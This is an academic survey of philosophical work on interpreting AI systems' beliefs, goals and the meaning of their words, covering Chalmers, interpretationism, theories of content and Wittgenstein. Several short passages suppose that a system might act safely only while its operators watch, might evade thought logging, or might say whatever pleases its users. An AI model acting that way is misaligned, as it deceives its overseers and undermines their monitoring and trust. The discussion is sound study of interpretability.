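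Another worry is that belief and desire are the wrong categories for AI. Some philosophers think they belong to an outdated theory even of humans, and neural networks are very unlike humans. Chalmers accepts that human psychology may be a misleading guide to AI. But he finds it hard to explain either people or AI systems without something close to goals and models of the world, so he expects that explanations will still need some kind of generalized attitude. He also expects AI systems to obey at least a version of the belief-desire-action principle.

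That last expectation needs evidence. If the principle is part of what beliefs and desires are, a system whose actions fitted no combination of them would have no beliefs or desires at all, rather than strange ones. We therefore have to find out whether models act in ways that beliefs and desires would explain.

### Solving for attitudes from computational facts

Chalmers proposes *computational interpretation* as a third project alongside Davidson's and Lewis's. Here the interpreter knows the algorithm a system is running and the states it is in. For a neural network, this means its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. She has to work out the system's propositional attitudes from these facts and relevant facts about the environment.

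The main departure from Davidson is that the interpreter can look inside the system. J. R. G. Williams's lookup table shows why this might matter. It behaves just as Sally does, so an interpreter limited to behaviour would have to attribute Sally's beliefs to it. There is also a practical reason to look inside, which is that a system that wanted the tank to explode, and believed its operators were watching, might behave exactly like a safe one until they left. In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) makes a related criticism of Microsoft engineers who studied GPT's intelligence. He calls their method "black-box interpretability" and recommends examining activations and weights instead.

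The environment is included because many philosophers think content depends partly on what surrounds a thinker. In Hilary Putnam's example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks like water but is chemically different. When people there say "water", they are talking about their own liquid. If the same holds for AI, two identical networks in different surroundings could have different beliefs. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings where they are available. Otherwise, she can often use a description that fits either place, such as "the clear liquid around here".

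Nobody could know enough about Karl to carry out Lewis's task. Chalmers thinks the prospects are better for AI, since researchers can know almost everything about a model's algorithm and check what it would do under other conditions. They still need a theory that connects these facts to attitudes, and no complete one exists. Chalmers hopes that partial theories, limited to some systems or attitudes, will be possible, and that work on AI will help develop them.

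### Thought logging

A *thought logging* system would put computational interpretation into practice by taking the algorithmic facts about an AI system as input and producing a running list of that system's attitudes. Chalmers gives a simple log for a system playing chess. It lists, in order, the goal of winning the game, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. (A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1.) The goal of moving the queen makes sense only because of the goal of winning and the judgement that the move will win.

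Lewis suggested a format for such entries in 1974. Each would give an attitude, its strength, the time, and a sentence in our language or Karl's that expresses the proposition. Lewis hoped that other attitudes could be analysed in terms of belief and desire, but Chalmers is willing to include them separately. Chalmers also allows for propositions that neither language can express, which might require new notation.

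A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible. Someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, that it is raining or pigs can fly, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most significant ones. Another option is to search for every attitude that meets some criterion. The choice matters for safety because a log of active attitudes would miss a dangerous goal that was dormant during logging, while a search might find it.

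Chalmers also describes three extensions. *Reason logging* would link an attitude to the earlier attitudes that led to it. Suppose two models both believe that a key is in the chest or the drawer. One inferred this from its belief that the key is in the chest, while the other read it in a note. If both learn that the chest is empty, only the model that read the note still has a reason to look in the drawer. A plain list of attitudes wouldn't show which earlier belief the inference depended on. *Mechanism logging* would add the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude. *Consciousness logging* would record conscious states. Chalmers thinks this would be harder, because it is much less clear how to get from computational facts to facts about consciousness.

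He expects thought logging to take decades to develop. Even then it wouldn't make AI safe, since a sophisticated system might find ways to evade it.

### How much holism Chalmers needs

A researcher could build much of a thought log without interpreting the whole system. Chalmers counts a method that finds one represented fact at a time as a limited form of propositional interpretability. He treats interpretationism as one of several theories of content, and expects a good theory to draw on both the information a state carries and how the system uses it. A researcher with a purely causal theory of content might be able to add beliefs to the log one by one.

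Chalmers notes that probing works for belief-like attitudes but doesn't obviously extend to goals when researchers have no independent information about those goals. If a probe is meant to detect a system's beliefs about a game board, researchers can compare its output with the actual board. To check a probe for goals, they would have to look at what the system does, which, according to the belief-desire-action principle, depends on its beliefs as well as its goals.

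So Chalmers is committed to a modest holism, on which an interpreter can't identify beliefs and desires wholly independently of each other. This is much weaker than Davidson's requirement that a theory cover every sentence of a language, and Chalmers's argument about concepts doesn't establish anything that strong. It shows that a list of concepts is incomplete, but one could complete the list by adding propositions and attitudes a few at a time.

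The 2025 paper is a draft, and according to its notes, more is planned on radical interpretation and on methods based on theories of content. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, still cites that version. The abstract raises the possibility that several incompatible sets of attitudes fit an AI system equally well, in which case there may be no unique log to recover.

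### Attitudes as explanations of behaviour

Interpretationism offers a more direct route to holism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, arrive at interpretationism through a puzzle about words. They begin with *bibliotechnism*, their name for the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.

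Bibliotechnism can be applied to new sentences as well as copied ones. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare because the original did. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's sentences can inherit meaning in a similar way, even when nobody has written them before. The individual words come from the training text, and the model reliably combines them into intelligible sentences because that text was intelligible; a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

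New names are a problem for this account. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If the name was new, nobody in the training data had used it for him, so it couldn't have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

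On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intention could belong to people, such as the model's creators or the person who wrote the prompt. But they think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process happened to generate the same prompt. They find it more promising to appeal to readers, who can learn something from the text. People could also learn from a frog that croaked only before rain and happened to sound like it was saying "rain", but its croak wouldn't be a word.

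If the model has intentions, standard theories of naming apply and the puzzle disappears. According to interpretationism, the model has intentions if the hypothesis that it does explains its behaviour well. For Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and is easy to derive predictions from. An apple's "desire" to reach the ground explains its fall badly, because we can't say independently when the apple has the desire. A person's desire for coffee is a better explanation of her behaviour, because it lets us predict that she will buy a cup, that she won't want another after drinking several, and that she may want one tomorrow.

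Their example for language models is a model that is told someone called Lu is a professor of French history. The model might then answer that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. The easiest way to predict these answers is to suppose that the model believes what it was told about Lu and has general beliefs about history professors. We couldn't predict anything about office hours from the belief about Lu alone. The method also works for mistakes. If the model wrongly answers that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge.

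This test is holistic because it applies to a body of behaviour and a set of attitudes together. A few inconsistent answers about Lu wouldn't show that the model has no beliefs, but an interpretationist would conclude that it has none if its answers to every question were radically inconsistent. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a similar requirement for philosophers who identify beliefs with dispositions to behave. Many of them think one can't describe the behaviour typical of a belief without mentioning desires, so they have to check whether all of a system's dispositions, taken together, are those of something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

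Lederman and Mahowald defend interpreting AI systems as wholes against the objection that it is unnecessary because a model's weights and inputs already explain everything it does. They answer that physics also explains why a person buys coffee, but nobody could use it to predict whether a friend will want some. Chalmers adds that an algorithmic explanation may predict an action without giving the system's reasons for it, and may miss patterns that hold across different algorithms. He concedes that algorithmic explanations will often predict better.

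These are good reasons to keep talking about attitudes, but Lederman and Mahowald also claim that progress in interpretability won't weaken the interpretationist case for attitudes. Their own criteria seem to allow that it could. They say that the early chatbot ELIZA had no beliefs, even if it could have fooled someone for an hour, because treating it as a lookup table explains its behaviour better. They also say that how good an explanation has to be may depend on its rivals. A short, accurate algorithmic account of a language model would be such a rival. No such account currently exists, and the techniques they survey typically involve training further complex models.

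Some critics think interpretationism sets too low a standard. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it over-ascribes mental states to artificial systems. Lederman and Mahowald don't find this worrying, since on many theories spiders and fish have beliefs too, and attributing beliefs to a model doesn't imply that it is conscious or especially intelligent. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues in the opposite direction, from the premise that models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions to the conclusion that what they write has no meaning, although people can still learn from it. The choice between these arguments depends on whether it is more certain that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre or that GPT-4 had no intention of referring to him. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the example is some evidence for intentions, and they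 have some sympathy for the view that such names don't refer.

### Whether the behaviour is stable enough

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether beliefs and desires explain models' behaviour. Interpretationists hold that beliefs and desires can only be attributed together. On their view, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. A model could therefore represent the world very well and still have no beliefs, if its behaviour were too disorganised.

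Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that a system that only produces text can't act in the relevant sense. They argue that a person who could act only through text might still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to make higher offers after playing the responder, while the GPT-4 version tended to ask for less as responder after making the offers. This suggests that the models can adjust to other players.

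Coding agents, which are language models that can use tools such as code editors, provide better evidence. They divide a task into smaller ones, write and test code across several files, and try something else when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that the agent has beliefs about the code, wants to give the user what they asked for, and intends to carry out its plan.

Goldstein and Levinstein raise several doubts about that description. The goals come from the user's prompt, and current agents start each session without memories of earlier ones. Neither point seems decisive, because employees often adopt goals that someone else has set, and people forget many of their beliefs, as Goldstein and Levinstein observe. Their more serious worry is that an agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork produced by its original training, later fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's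 prompt, whereas the interpretationist needs those goals to make sense together.

They consider instability potentially the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a prompt can produce very different behaviour. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the name "robustness strategy" for arguments that appeal to such failures to undercut a reason for attributing minds to models. Undercutting that reason does not show that models have no minds, and Chalmers thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, he would say it has a false belief. If its answer changes with the prompt, he compares it to a person who is somewhere between believing something and not believing it.

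Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the instability may hide a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The model would then say different things to different people without changing its mind. But this makes interpretation harder, because if a model says whatever will please its user, its statements are poor evidence of what it believes, and Davidson's interpreter needs that evidence to begin. She could also explain almost any answer by supposing that the model thought it would please the user. To predict the model's answers, she would have to know beforehand what it expects its users to like.

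Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence is suggestive but not decisive. They recommend testing whether a model's strategy in a game survives changes to the prompt. They also think the question is easier for *representationalists*, who hold that a belief is an internal state with a certain content and causal role, since researchers can examine all of a model's internal states. But representationalists can't ignore the rest of the system either. Even on Fodor's view, Goldstein and Levinstein say, a state has to play the right part in the larger system to be a belief, and beliefs generally can't be separated entirely from desires.

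### Which whole to interpret

Goldstein and Levinstein also reply to the problem of instability by arguing that each session with a model produces a different agent. If someone asks for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. Chalmers similarly argues that people using a chatbot are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware.

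If this is right, an interpreter who wants to make sense of a system's behaviour as a whole should usually interpret a conversation. But the features that researchers label belong to a network that is the same in every conversation. The Golden Gate Bridge feature would be part of the network underlying the poet, the chess player and millions of other agents with different beliefs and goals. An interpretationist who wants to support the label has to explain how facts about all these agents could give a shared feature its content.

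She could also decline to try. As Lederman and Mahowald emphasise, interpretationism doesn't require a belief to correspond to any particular internal state. A model could believe that the bridge is in San Francisco even if no direction in its activations represented the bridge. The case for interpreting systems as wholes is therefore strongest for beliefs and goals. It gives much less support to the claim that a feature's label depends on interpreting the whole system.

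## Theories of content that do not interpret the whole system

Many philosophers think a researcher needs only a general account of content to defend the label on a single feature, and doesn't first have to work out what the system believes or wants.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives an invented example useful for comparing such accounts. Engineers further train BERT, an early language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model misclassified the noun "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose she finds an internal state, V, that is usually active when the model processes a verb and is also active for "waltzes" in this sentence. Her explanation is right only if V represents verbs and therefore misrepresents this word.

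### Information, function and use

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever it correlates with. V is active much more often for verbs than for other words, so it represents verbs. But V is also active for "waltzes", and perhaps for other nouns that look like verbs, so it correlates even better with "verb or noun that looks like a verb". If that is its content, the model made no mistake, just as the frog was never wrong if its state meant "fly or bee". Correlation also allows less contrived interpretations. Søgaard observes in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) that a model that distinguishes verbs from nouns may look very much like one that distinguishes processes from things. A waltz is a process, so if V represents processes, it is correctly active for "waltzes" and the researcher's explanation fails.

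*Teleological* theories add the state's history. A state represents what it has the function of tracking, a function it gets from natural selection or learning. If training strengthened V because it was active for verbs, V represents verbs even when a noun activates it. But BERT first learned to fill in hidden words and recognise which sentences follow one another, and tracking either verbs or processes might have helped with that. It later learned to judge grammar, which favours tracking verbs, because replacing a noun with a verb can make a sentence ungrammatical even if both words name the same process.

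Harding points out that it is unclear how to combine such stages, or whether learning from examples in a prompt counts. Teleological theorists also disagree about which failures are errors. If V works exactly as it did in training, but the new text contains an unusual number of nouns like "waltzes", some theorists would deny that V misrepresents anything.

According to use theories, what V represents depends on what V does. Suppose V's activity causes later layers to treat "waltzes" as a second verb, leaving the sentence with one verb too many. That would be hard to explain if V represented processes. But if later layers treat every word that activates V as a verb, nothing about their behaviour makes it a mistake to treat "waltzes" as one. A role wholly inside the network may also fail to connect V with anything outside it. This matters less for representing verbs, which occur in the text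 itself, than for representing bridges. Harding notes that philosophers who explain content by a state's role must either add a separate account of reference or count roles that extend beyond the network.

Basing content on use may also bring holism back, because what V causes depends on which other states are active. If all of V's effects matter, its content depends on much of the network. Avoiding this requires saying which effects count. In Nicholas Shea's theory, as Harding describes it, a state represents something if the information it carries helps explain how the system performs a task that learning or selection has made stable. V's effects on judgements of grammar would then matter, and its other effects could be ignored. Shea adds that the explanation must be direct. Søgaard reports Frances Egan's objection that judgements of directness rest partly on which explanation is simplest.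 If so, what V represents would depend partly on what people find convenient.

### Harding's criteria

Harding doesn't choose between these theories. She takes three conditions that most of them accept in some form and turns them into tests for language models. A component's activations represent a property if:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
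- **Misrepresentation:** the activation for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

To test for information, researchers train a probe and see whether it can predict the property on new inputs. Harding justifies this with a measure from information theory:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h is the activation, and H measures uncertainty. The information h carries about Z is the amount by which learning h reduces uncertainty about Z. A probe's average error can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains, so a low error guarantees that the activations carry a lot of information about Z.

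To test whether a model uses information in an activation, researchers remove that information, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model does worse. This is difficult partly because nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Harding therefore asks researchers to remove it relative to every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers, but identifying those probes is an open problem. Activations also carry information about several properties at once. To complete "The man with the children … at us" with "waves" and not "wave", a model may use both the number of each noun and the structure of the sentence. If an intervention meant to remove number also damages structure, researchers can't conclude from a worse result that the model was using number.

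Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. A state misrepresents an input if it leads the later layers to process that input as though it had a property it lacks. In the example, V misrepresents "waltzes" because it leads the later layers to process a noun as a verb. As with the plural verb, researchers could test this by changing V and checking whether the model then gets the sentence right.

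*Representation in large language models* (2025) proposes similar conditions but leaves out the one about misrepresentation, on the grounds that misrepresentation explains nothing on its own and so doesn't belong in a list of criteria for diagnosing representation. Tying the criteria to a particular task also makes the resulting claims less general. Perhaps researchers can recognise a representation without testing for errors first, but someone who says that BERT mistook a noun for a verb still has to explain what makes it a mistake, and Harding's appeal to a task helps with that.

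Harding's approach is slightly holistic. A single activation is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, which depends on the pattern across many inputs. A researcher therefore can't interpret V from the sentence about waltzes alone, any more than Davidson's interpreter could learn what "sork" meant from one observation. The researcher doesn't need to know the contents of the network's other states, but does need to know what task the system is performing, which Harding stipulates. Her criteria can show that V represents verbs relative to the task of judging grammar, but they don't explain what would make that the right task to consider.

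### Reference inherited from other speakers

People were already using the words in a model's output to refer to things, which gives those words an advantage over the model's internal states. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer too. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke texts the same sentence after reading it in a very short article. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, and Luke knows nothing else of substance about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke has still said something false about Peano, because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. The ants have no such connection to Peano and have said nothing.

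Suppose a language model trains on the article and produces the sentence. Its ignorance of Peano can't be what prevents the name from referring, since Luke is ignorant too and still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether the model belongs to the community. Models such as ChatGPT use language in ordinary ways, which is some evidence that these models belong, but Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have a decisive argument. They also describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learns to exchange messages through a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. This shows that a speaker can refer to things without having perceived them. But Izzy is a person, so someone who thinks reference requires intentions can accept the example and still deny that models refer.

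In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) propose a theory that doesn't require intentions. They describe an imaginary system, SmartCredit, that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the calculations, but they don't help. It then says that no single neuron's output means anything and that only the network as a whole assesses her. The training history is more informative. Engineers adjusted the network until its scores matched those human assessors had given in earlier cases. With different data, the same initial program might have learned to predict people's favourite films.

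Cappelen and Dever are *externalists*, who hold that content depends partly on things outside the system. They think existing externalist theories include conditions that suit only humans, and they try to remove those conditions. On their account, a system can denote an object if the object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. They suggest choosing the theory of content that would give interpreters the most knowledge.

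Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that many philosophers have applied the wrong kind of theory by asking whether models meet the conditions for having meaningful mental states. For example, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that a model can acquire a function that involves the world when people rate its answers for truth. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training should determine whether a model has content, when most of its abilities come from learning to predict text. (The objection is weaker for a model that owes more of its abilities to later training.) Prediction itself doesn't seem to give a model a function that involves the world, since a model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words referred to nothing.

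Theories of what *words* mean are less demanding. Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who can interact with the thing named, from its consumers, who rely on information already in circulation. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every name they use. Ruth Millikan explains a word's meaning by the function that has kept speakers and hearers using it. The meaning depends on the word's history, so a speaker need not have any particular thought on each occasion. The ants' tracks are a coincidence and have no such history. Grindrod thinks a model's words have one, because training makes the model sensitive to the factors that have led people to use them. A program that picks each word based only on the one before it isn't sensitive enough. But the difference seems to be one of degree, and Grindrod doesn't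 say how much sensitivity is required.

### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept that ignorance does not prevent speakers from referring to things, but argue that speakers still need intentions. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, even though her listeners naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Her intention therefore helps determine what "bat" means in her sentence.

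Hattangadi and Schoubye think the point applies to unambiguous words as well. Any string of letters could have endlessly many meanings under different conventions, and something must determine which conventions a speaker is following. "There is something in the boot" may be about footwear in Canadian English and about a car in British English. The speaker doesn't need to think about conventions consciously, because an intention can be implicit in the way her concepts guide what she says. They also cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, whose work inspired much of externalism. He held that someone who learns the name "Napoleon" must intend to use it as others do. If the learner decides to give the name to his pet aardvark, he is no longer referring to the emperor.

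They then argue that models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. Models learn to predict tokens, which often don't match meaningful words. The same kind of network can also train on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its vectors as standing for language. Hattangadi and Schoubye add that a model uses the same vector for "bat" whether the text is about animals or sport.

That last claim holds only for a token's initial vector, before attention adds information from the surrounding words. After that, a model can distinguish the two kinds of bat internally. This doesn't show that the model has intentions, but it removes one reason to think it couldn't.

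The conclusion is also hard to accept. Hattangadi and Schoubye hold that if someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that bats can, there is no fact about what "bat" means in the answer. On their view, a reader who took it to mean sports equipment would be choosing an unhelpful interpretation but, strictly speaking, wouldn't be misunderstanding anything. They think the answer seems meaningful because we treat it as if a competent speaker had written it, which is a useful pretence.

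Externalists have several replies. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a speaker may need an implicit intention to use words as the community does, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. Grindrod draws on Emma Borg's point that intentions may be needed to establish a convention but not each time someone follows it. Grindrod admits that words like "that" remain difficult, since theories that don't appeal to intentions usually appeal to gestures or perceptual surroundings, which models mostly lack.

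*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* looks to the intentions of a model's designers, who meant it to produce true and relevant answers. A bank's automated email can refer to a particular Samuel even though no employee has him in mind, but in that case a form Samuel filled in connects the name to him. A designer's general intention that answers should be true doesn't obviously settle which Samuel a chatbot is writing about. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's own descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence.

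How much interpretation is necessary depends on whether words need a speaker's or writer's intentions to refer. If they do, a researcher with a theory of reference for a model's output must also show that the model, or a person behind it, has the right intentions. Lederman and Mahowald looked for these intentions in the model and turned to interpretationism. If words don't need intentions, a researcher can say what "Peano" refers to without deciding whether the model believes or wants anything.

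### Søgaard's comparison of the positions

Søgaard sorts the debate by the kinds of meaning that each position attributes to models. *Inferential* meaning relates pieces of text to each other, as when "buying a car" implies "buying a vehicle". *Referential* meaning relates words to things. He finds five positions in the literature and adds a sixth.

| Position | Inferential meaning | Referential meaning |
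|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches the structure of what the words are about |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, because communication links the model to the things named |
| 5 | Yes | Only for chatbots, because people give them feedback |
| 6 | Yes | Yes, through both internal structure and external links |

Søgaard assigns the fourth position to Cappelen and Dever and to Mandelkern and Linzen, and the fifth to Coelho Mollo and Millière. He suspects that most people who claim to hold the first position really hold the second, since models plainly draw inferences they haven't memorised. Hattangadi and Schoubye are an exception. They deny that even "and" has a meaning in a model's output, although a model may use it according to the rules of logic.

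In support of the third position, Søgaard cites experiments in which researchers aligned the vector spaces of two languages and extracted a bilingual dictionary without any sample translations. This works because models arrange words similarly across languages. Researchers have also found simple mappings between language models and image models. Søgaard says these results support "weak" reference, a relation to other representations of the world, and distinguishes this from reference to the world itself. An externalist could accept the evidence and say it leaves the original question open.

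Søgaard's objection to the fifth position is that feedback might leave a model's weights unchanged. Two models could then be identical even though only one had referential meaning, which he finds absurd. But externalists accept that identical systems can differ in content. Søgaard's own position seems to have a similar consequence, since he thinks communicative links fix the reference of some words, such as proper names.

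He objects that the fourth position is too permissive. Suppose two models have seen the sentence "Benny slams the door". One predicts "door" because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". The first seems to understand the sentence better, yet both have the same causal links to it. This is a good objection to the claim that causal links are enough for understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen make a narrower claim about whether a model's *words* refer. A speaker can use a word that refers while understanding very little.

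### Identical networks with different contents

Externalism makes it harder to read content off a network's internals. Suppose that Putnam's distant planet also has a bridge just like the Golden Gate Bridge, and that its inhabitants have written the same texts about it as we have about ours. A model trained there could have the same weights and activations as Claude 3 Sonnet, yet many externalists would say that its feature 31164353 represents a different bridge. Measuring activations could not reveal this difference.

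Researchers usually know where a model's training text came from, so they can often solve this problem by including that information in their evidence. Søgaard gives a case closer to practice, in which one company trains a copy of a model to avoid sexism, another trains a copy to be socialist, and the two copies happen to become identical. If training history helps determine content, the same sentence might mean different things coming from each copy, and users could never tell from what the models write.

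One response is to distinguish *wide* content, which depends on the surroundings, from *narrow* content, which internal duplicates always share. The two bridge features would have the same narrow content, roughly "the bridge that people around here call the Golden Gate Bridge". Chalmers similarly suggests describing water as "the clear liquid around here". Narrow content is enough for many predictions, since the two models would respond to the same prompts in the same way.

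It is less clear what narrow content consists in. One option is a state's role in the system's reasoning, but Hattangadi and Schoubye object that a role has too many interpretations. A circuit that follows the logical pattern of "and" could equally be combining voltages or switch settings. It expresses "and" only if what it combines has propositional content. As an argument that "and" is meaningless, this relies on their earlier argument that a model's outputs have no propositional content. But it does suggest that the content of one state may depend on the contents of others. A researcher who uses narrow content to avoid studying a network's surroundings may therefore have to interpret much more of the network itself.

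### What these theories share with radical interpretation

These theories address Lewis's general question of how facts that don't mention meaning can determine what something means. Some of them keep a version of charity. Cappelen and Dever, for example, favour the theory that gives interpreters the most knowledge. Their rule is close to Davidson's assumption that speakers are mostly right, but it concerns what the interpreter learns and doesn't require the system to have beliefs.

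These theories drop the requirement to work out meanings, beliefs and desires together. They don't assume that the system is rational or require a theory that covers every sentence. This makes them better suited to features in a network that serves millions of conversations. V has the same training history whether the model is writing poetry or playing chess, so it can have the same content in both conversations, even if they involve agents with different goals.

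These theories also do not explain how the contents of single states combine into a proposition, or what makes a state a belief rather than a goal. Chalmers found both missing from a list of active concepts.

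## Wittgensteinian objections to systematic theories of meaning

Davidson and Lewis disagree with many theorists of content about how much an interpreter has to explain at once, but all of them look for general principles that settle what particular words or states mean. Philosophers who follow Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work think such principles are the wrong thing to look for. Their case rests mainly on his *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, and on notes he dictated to students in the 1930s.

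Wittgenstein was objecting partly to his own earlier view. In the *Tractatus* (1921), he asked how people understand sentences they have never encountered. He answered that they understand the parts, which is now the usual answer. In *Two Conceptions of Language*, Hacker (2012) observes that this problem never comes up in anything Wittgenstein wrote after 1929, and suspects that he had come to think it bogus. Hacker contrasts two conceptions of language. On the "calculus conception", which he attributes to Davidson and the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett, among others, a language is a system of rules that assigns a meaning to every sentence. On the "anthropological conception", speaking a language is a practice that people learn by taking part in it.

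### Meaning as use

Wittgenstein opens the *Blue Book* by asking what the meaning of a word is, then suggests asking instead what an explanation of a word's meaning looks like. Similarly, it is easier to say what length is after asking how people measure it. He says the original question gives us "a mental cramp" because "meaning" is a noun and we look for a thing that it names.

Wittgenstein argues that a mental image is not what gives a sign its life. Someone told to fetch a red flower might carry a red image in mind and compare flowers with it, but a chart matching colour names to coloured squares would do the same job. Nobody thinks that a painted square could give the word "red" its life. The square is another sign, which the person has to know how to use. Most people would just look around and pick a flower. If the order were "imagine a red patch", nobody would think they first had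 to imagine another red patch to use as a pattern. Wittgenstein concludes that if anything is the life of a sign, it is the sign's use.

Wittgenstein says in §43 of the *Investigations* that for a large class of cases, "though not for all", we can define the meaning of a word as its use in the language. Hutchinson (2007), in *What's the Point of Elucidation?*, complains that philosophers who credit Wittgenstein with a "use theory of meaning" ignore this qualification. Hacker agrees that the remark isn't a theory, and cites personal names as an exception because they have a use but no meaning that matters to their use.

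Davidson also thought that assigning objects to expressions explains nothing, and Ludwig, in *Davidson and Wittgenstein*, gives an example that shows why. Someone who learns that "Schnee ist weiss" means the proposition that snow is white can now understand the German sentence. Suppose we name that proposition "Bob". Someone who learns only that "Schnee ist weiss" means Bob has heard about the same object but still can't understand the sentence. The first learner could understand it because she already knew how to use the English words "snow is white".

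### The variety of uses

Davidson wanted to explain every sentence by stating the conditions under which it is true. Wittgenstein's remarks on the variety of language supply an argument against any such uniform treatment:

1. A systematic theory of meaning gives one form of explanation for all sentences, and explains each word by what it contributes to them.
2. People do very different things with words and sentences (§§11, 23).
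3. No single feature is common to all these uses and makes them all language (§§65–67).
4. So no single form of explanation fits them all.

Wittgenstein supports the second premise with *language games*, which are stretches of talk, often simple and invented, together with the activities they belong to. In §1 a shopper hands over a slip marked "five red apples", and the shopkeeper does something different with each word. He opens the drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a colour chart, and recites the numbers up to five, taking out an apple for each. In the *Brown Book*, Wittgenstein remarks that people who describe learning a language as learning the names of things are thinking primarily of words like "man", "sugar" and "table" rather than words like "today". §23 also lists things people do with sentences, including giving orders, guessing riddles, cursing and praying.

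The third premise depends on the idea of *family resemblance*. Games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities, as members of a family may share a nose or a way of walking without all sharing any one thing. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall has no opponent to beat. Many also take skill, though ring-a-ring-a-roses does not. Wittgenstein thinks the same is true of language. In the *Blue Book* he says that we expect to find a common feature because of a "craving for generality", which he traces partly to admiration for the way science explains many phenomena by a few laws.

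Hacker and Gordon Baker developed the argument in their 1984 book, *Language, Sense and Nonsense*. Orders and questions are not true or false, so a theory based on truth needs a way to include them. The usual way is to divide each sentence into a content and a marker of what the speaker is doing with it. "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" then have the same content, *that the door is shut*, with the markers "it is the case", "is it the case" and "make it the case". Many sentences don't fit this analysis. "Could you pass the salt, please?", for example, is a request, not a question about whether the hearer could. Hacker also borrows the point from §22 that we could rewrite every statement as a question with an answer, such as "Is it raining? Yes", but that wouldn't show that every statement contains a question. Similarly, rewriting an order so that it contains a statement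 doesn't show that orders contain statements.

Hacker also objects that the shared content of a proper order would always be false when the speaker gives it, because it makes sense to tell someone to shut a door only if the door is open. This would conflict with the idea that contents are true or false timelessly. This objection seems weaker, because the content could be that the hearer shuts the door soon after the order, which is true if she obeys and false if she doesn't. Davidson's account of truth already allows for times.

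Sentences can also have a systematic structure even though people do many different things with them. Someone who can make statements, ask questions and give orders about doors can do the same with windows as soon as they learn the word "window". This would be surprising unless "window" contributed the same thing to all three kinds of sentence. Hacker accepts much of this. He agrees that a sentence's meaning depends on its words, and that an ordinary explanation of a word serves equally well for statements, questions and orders. But he rejects Frege's principle that words have meaning only in sentences, citing shopping lists and crosswords as counterexamples. He also denies that what a word contributes to a sentence is a contribution to its truth conditions.

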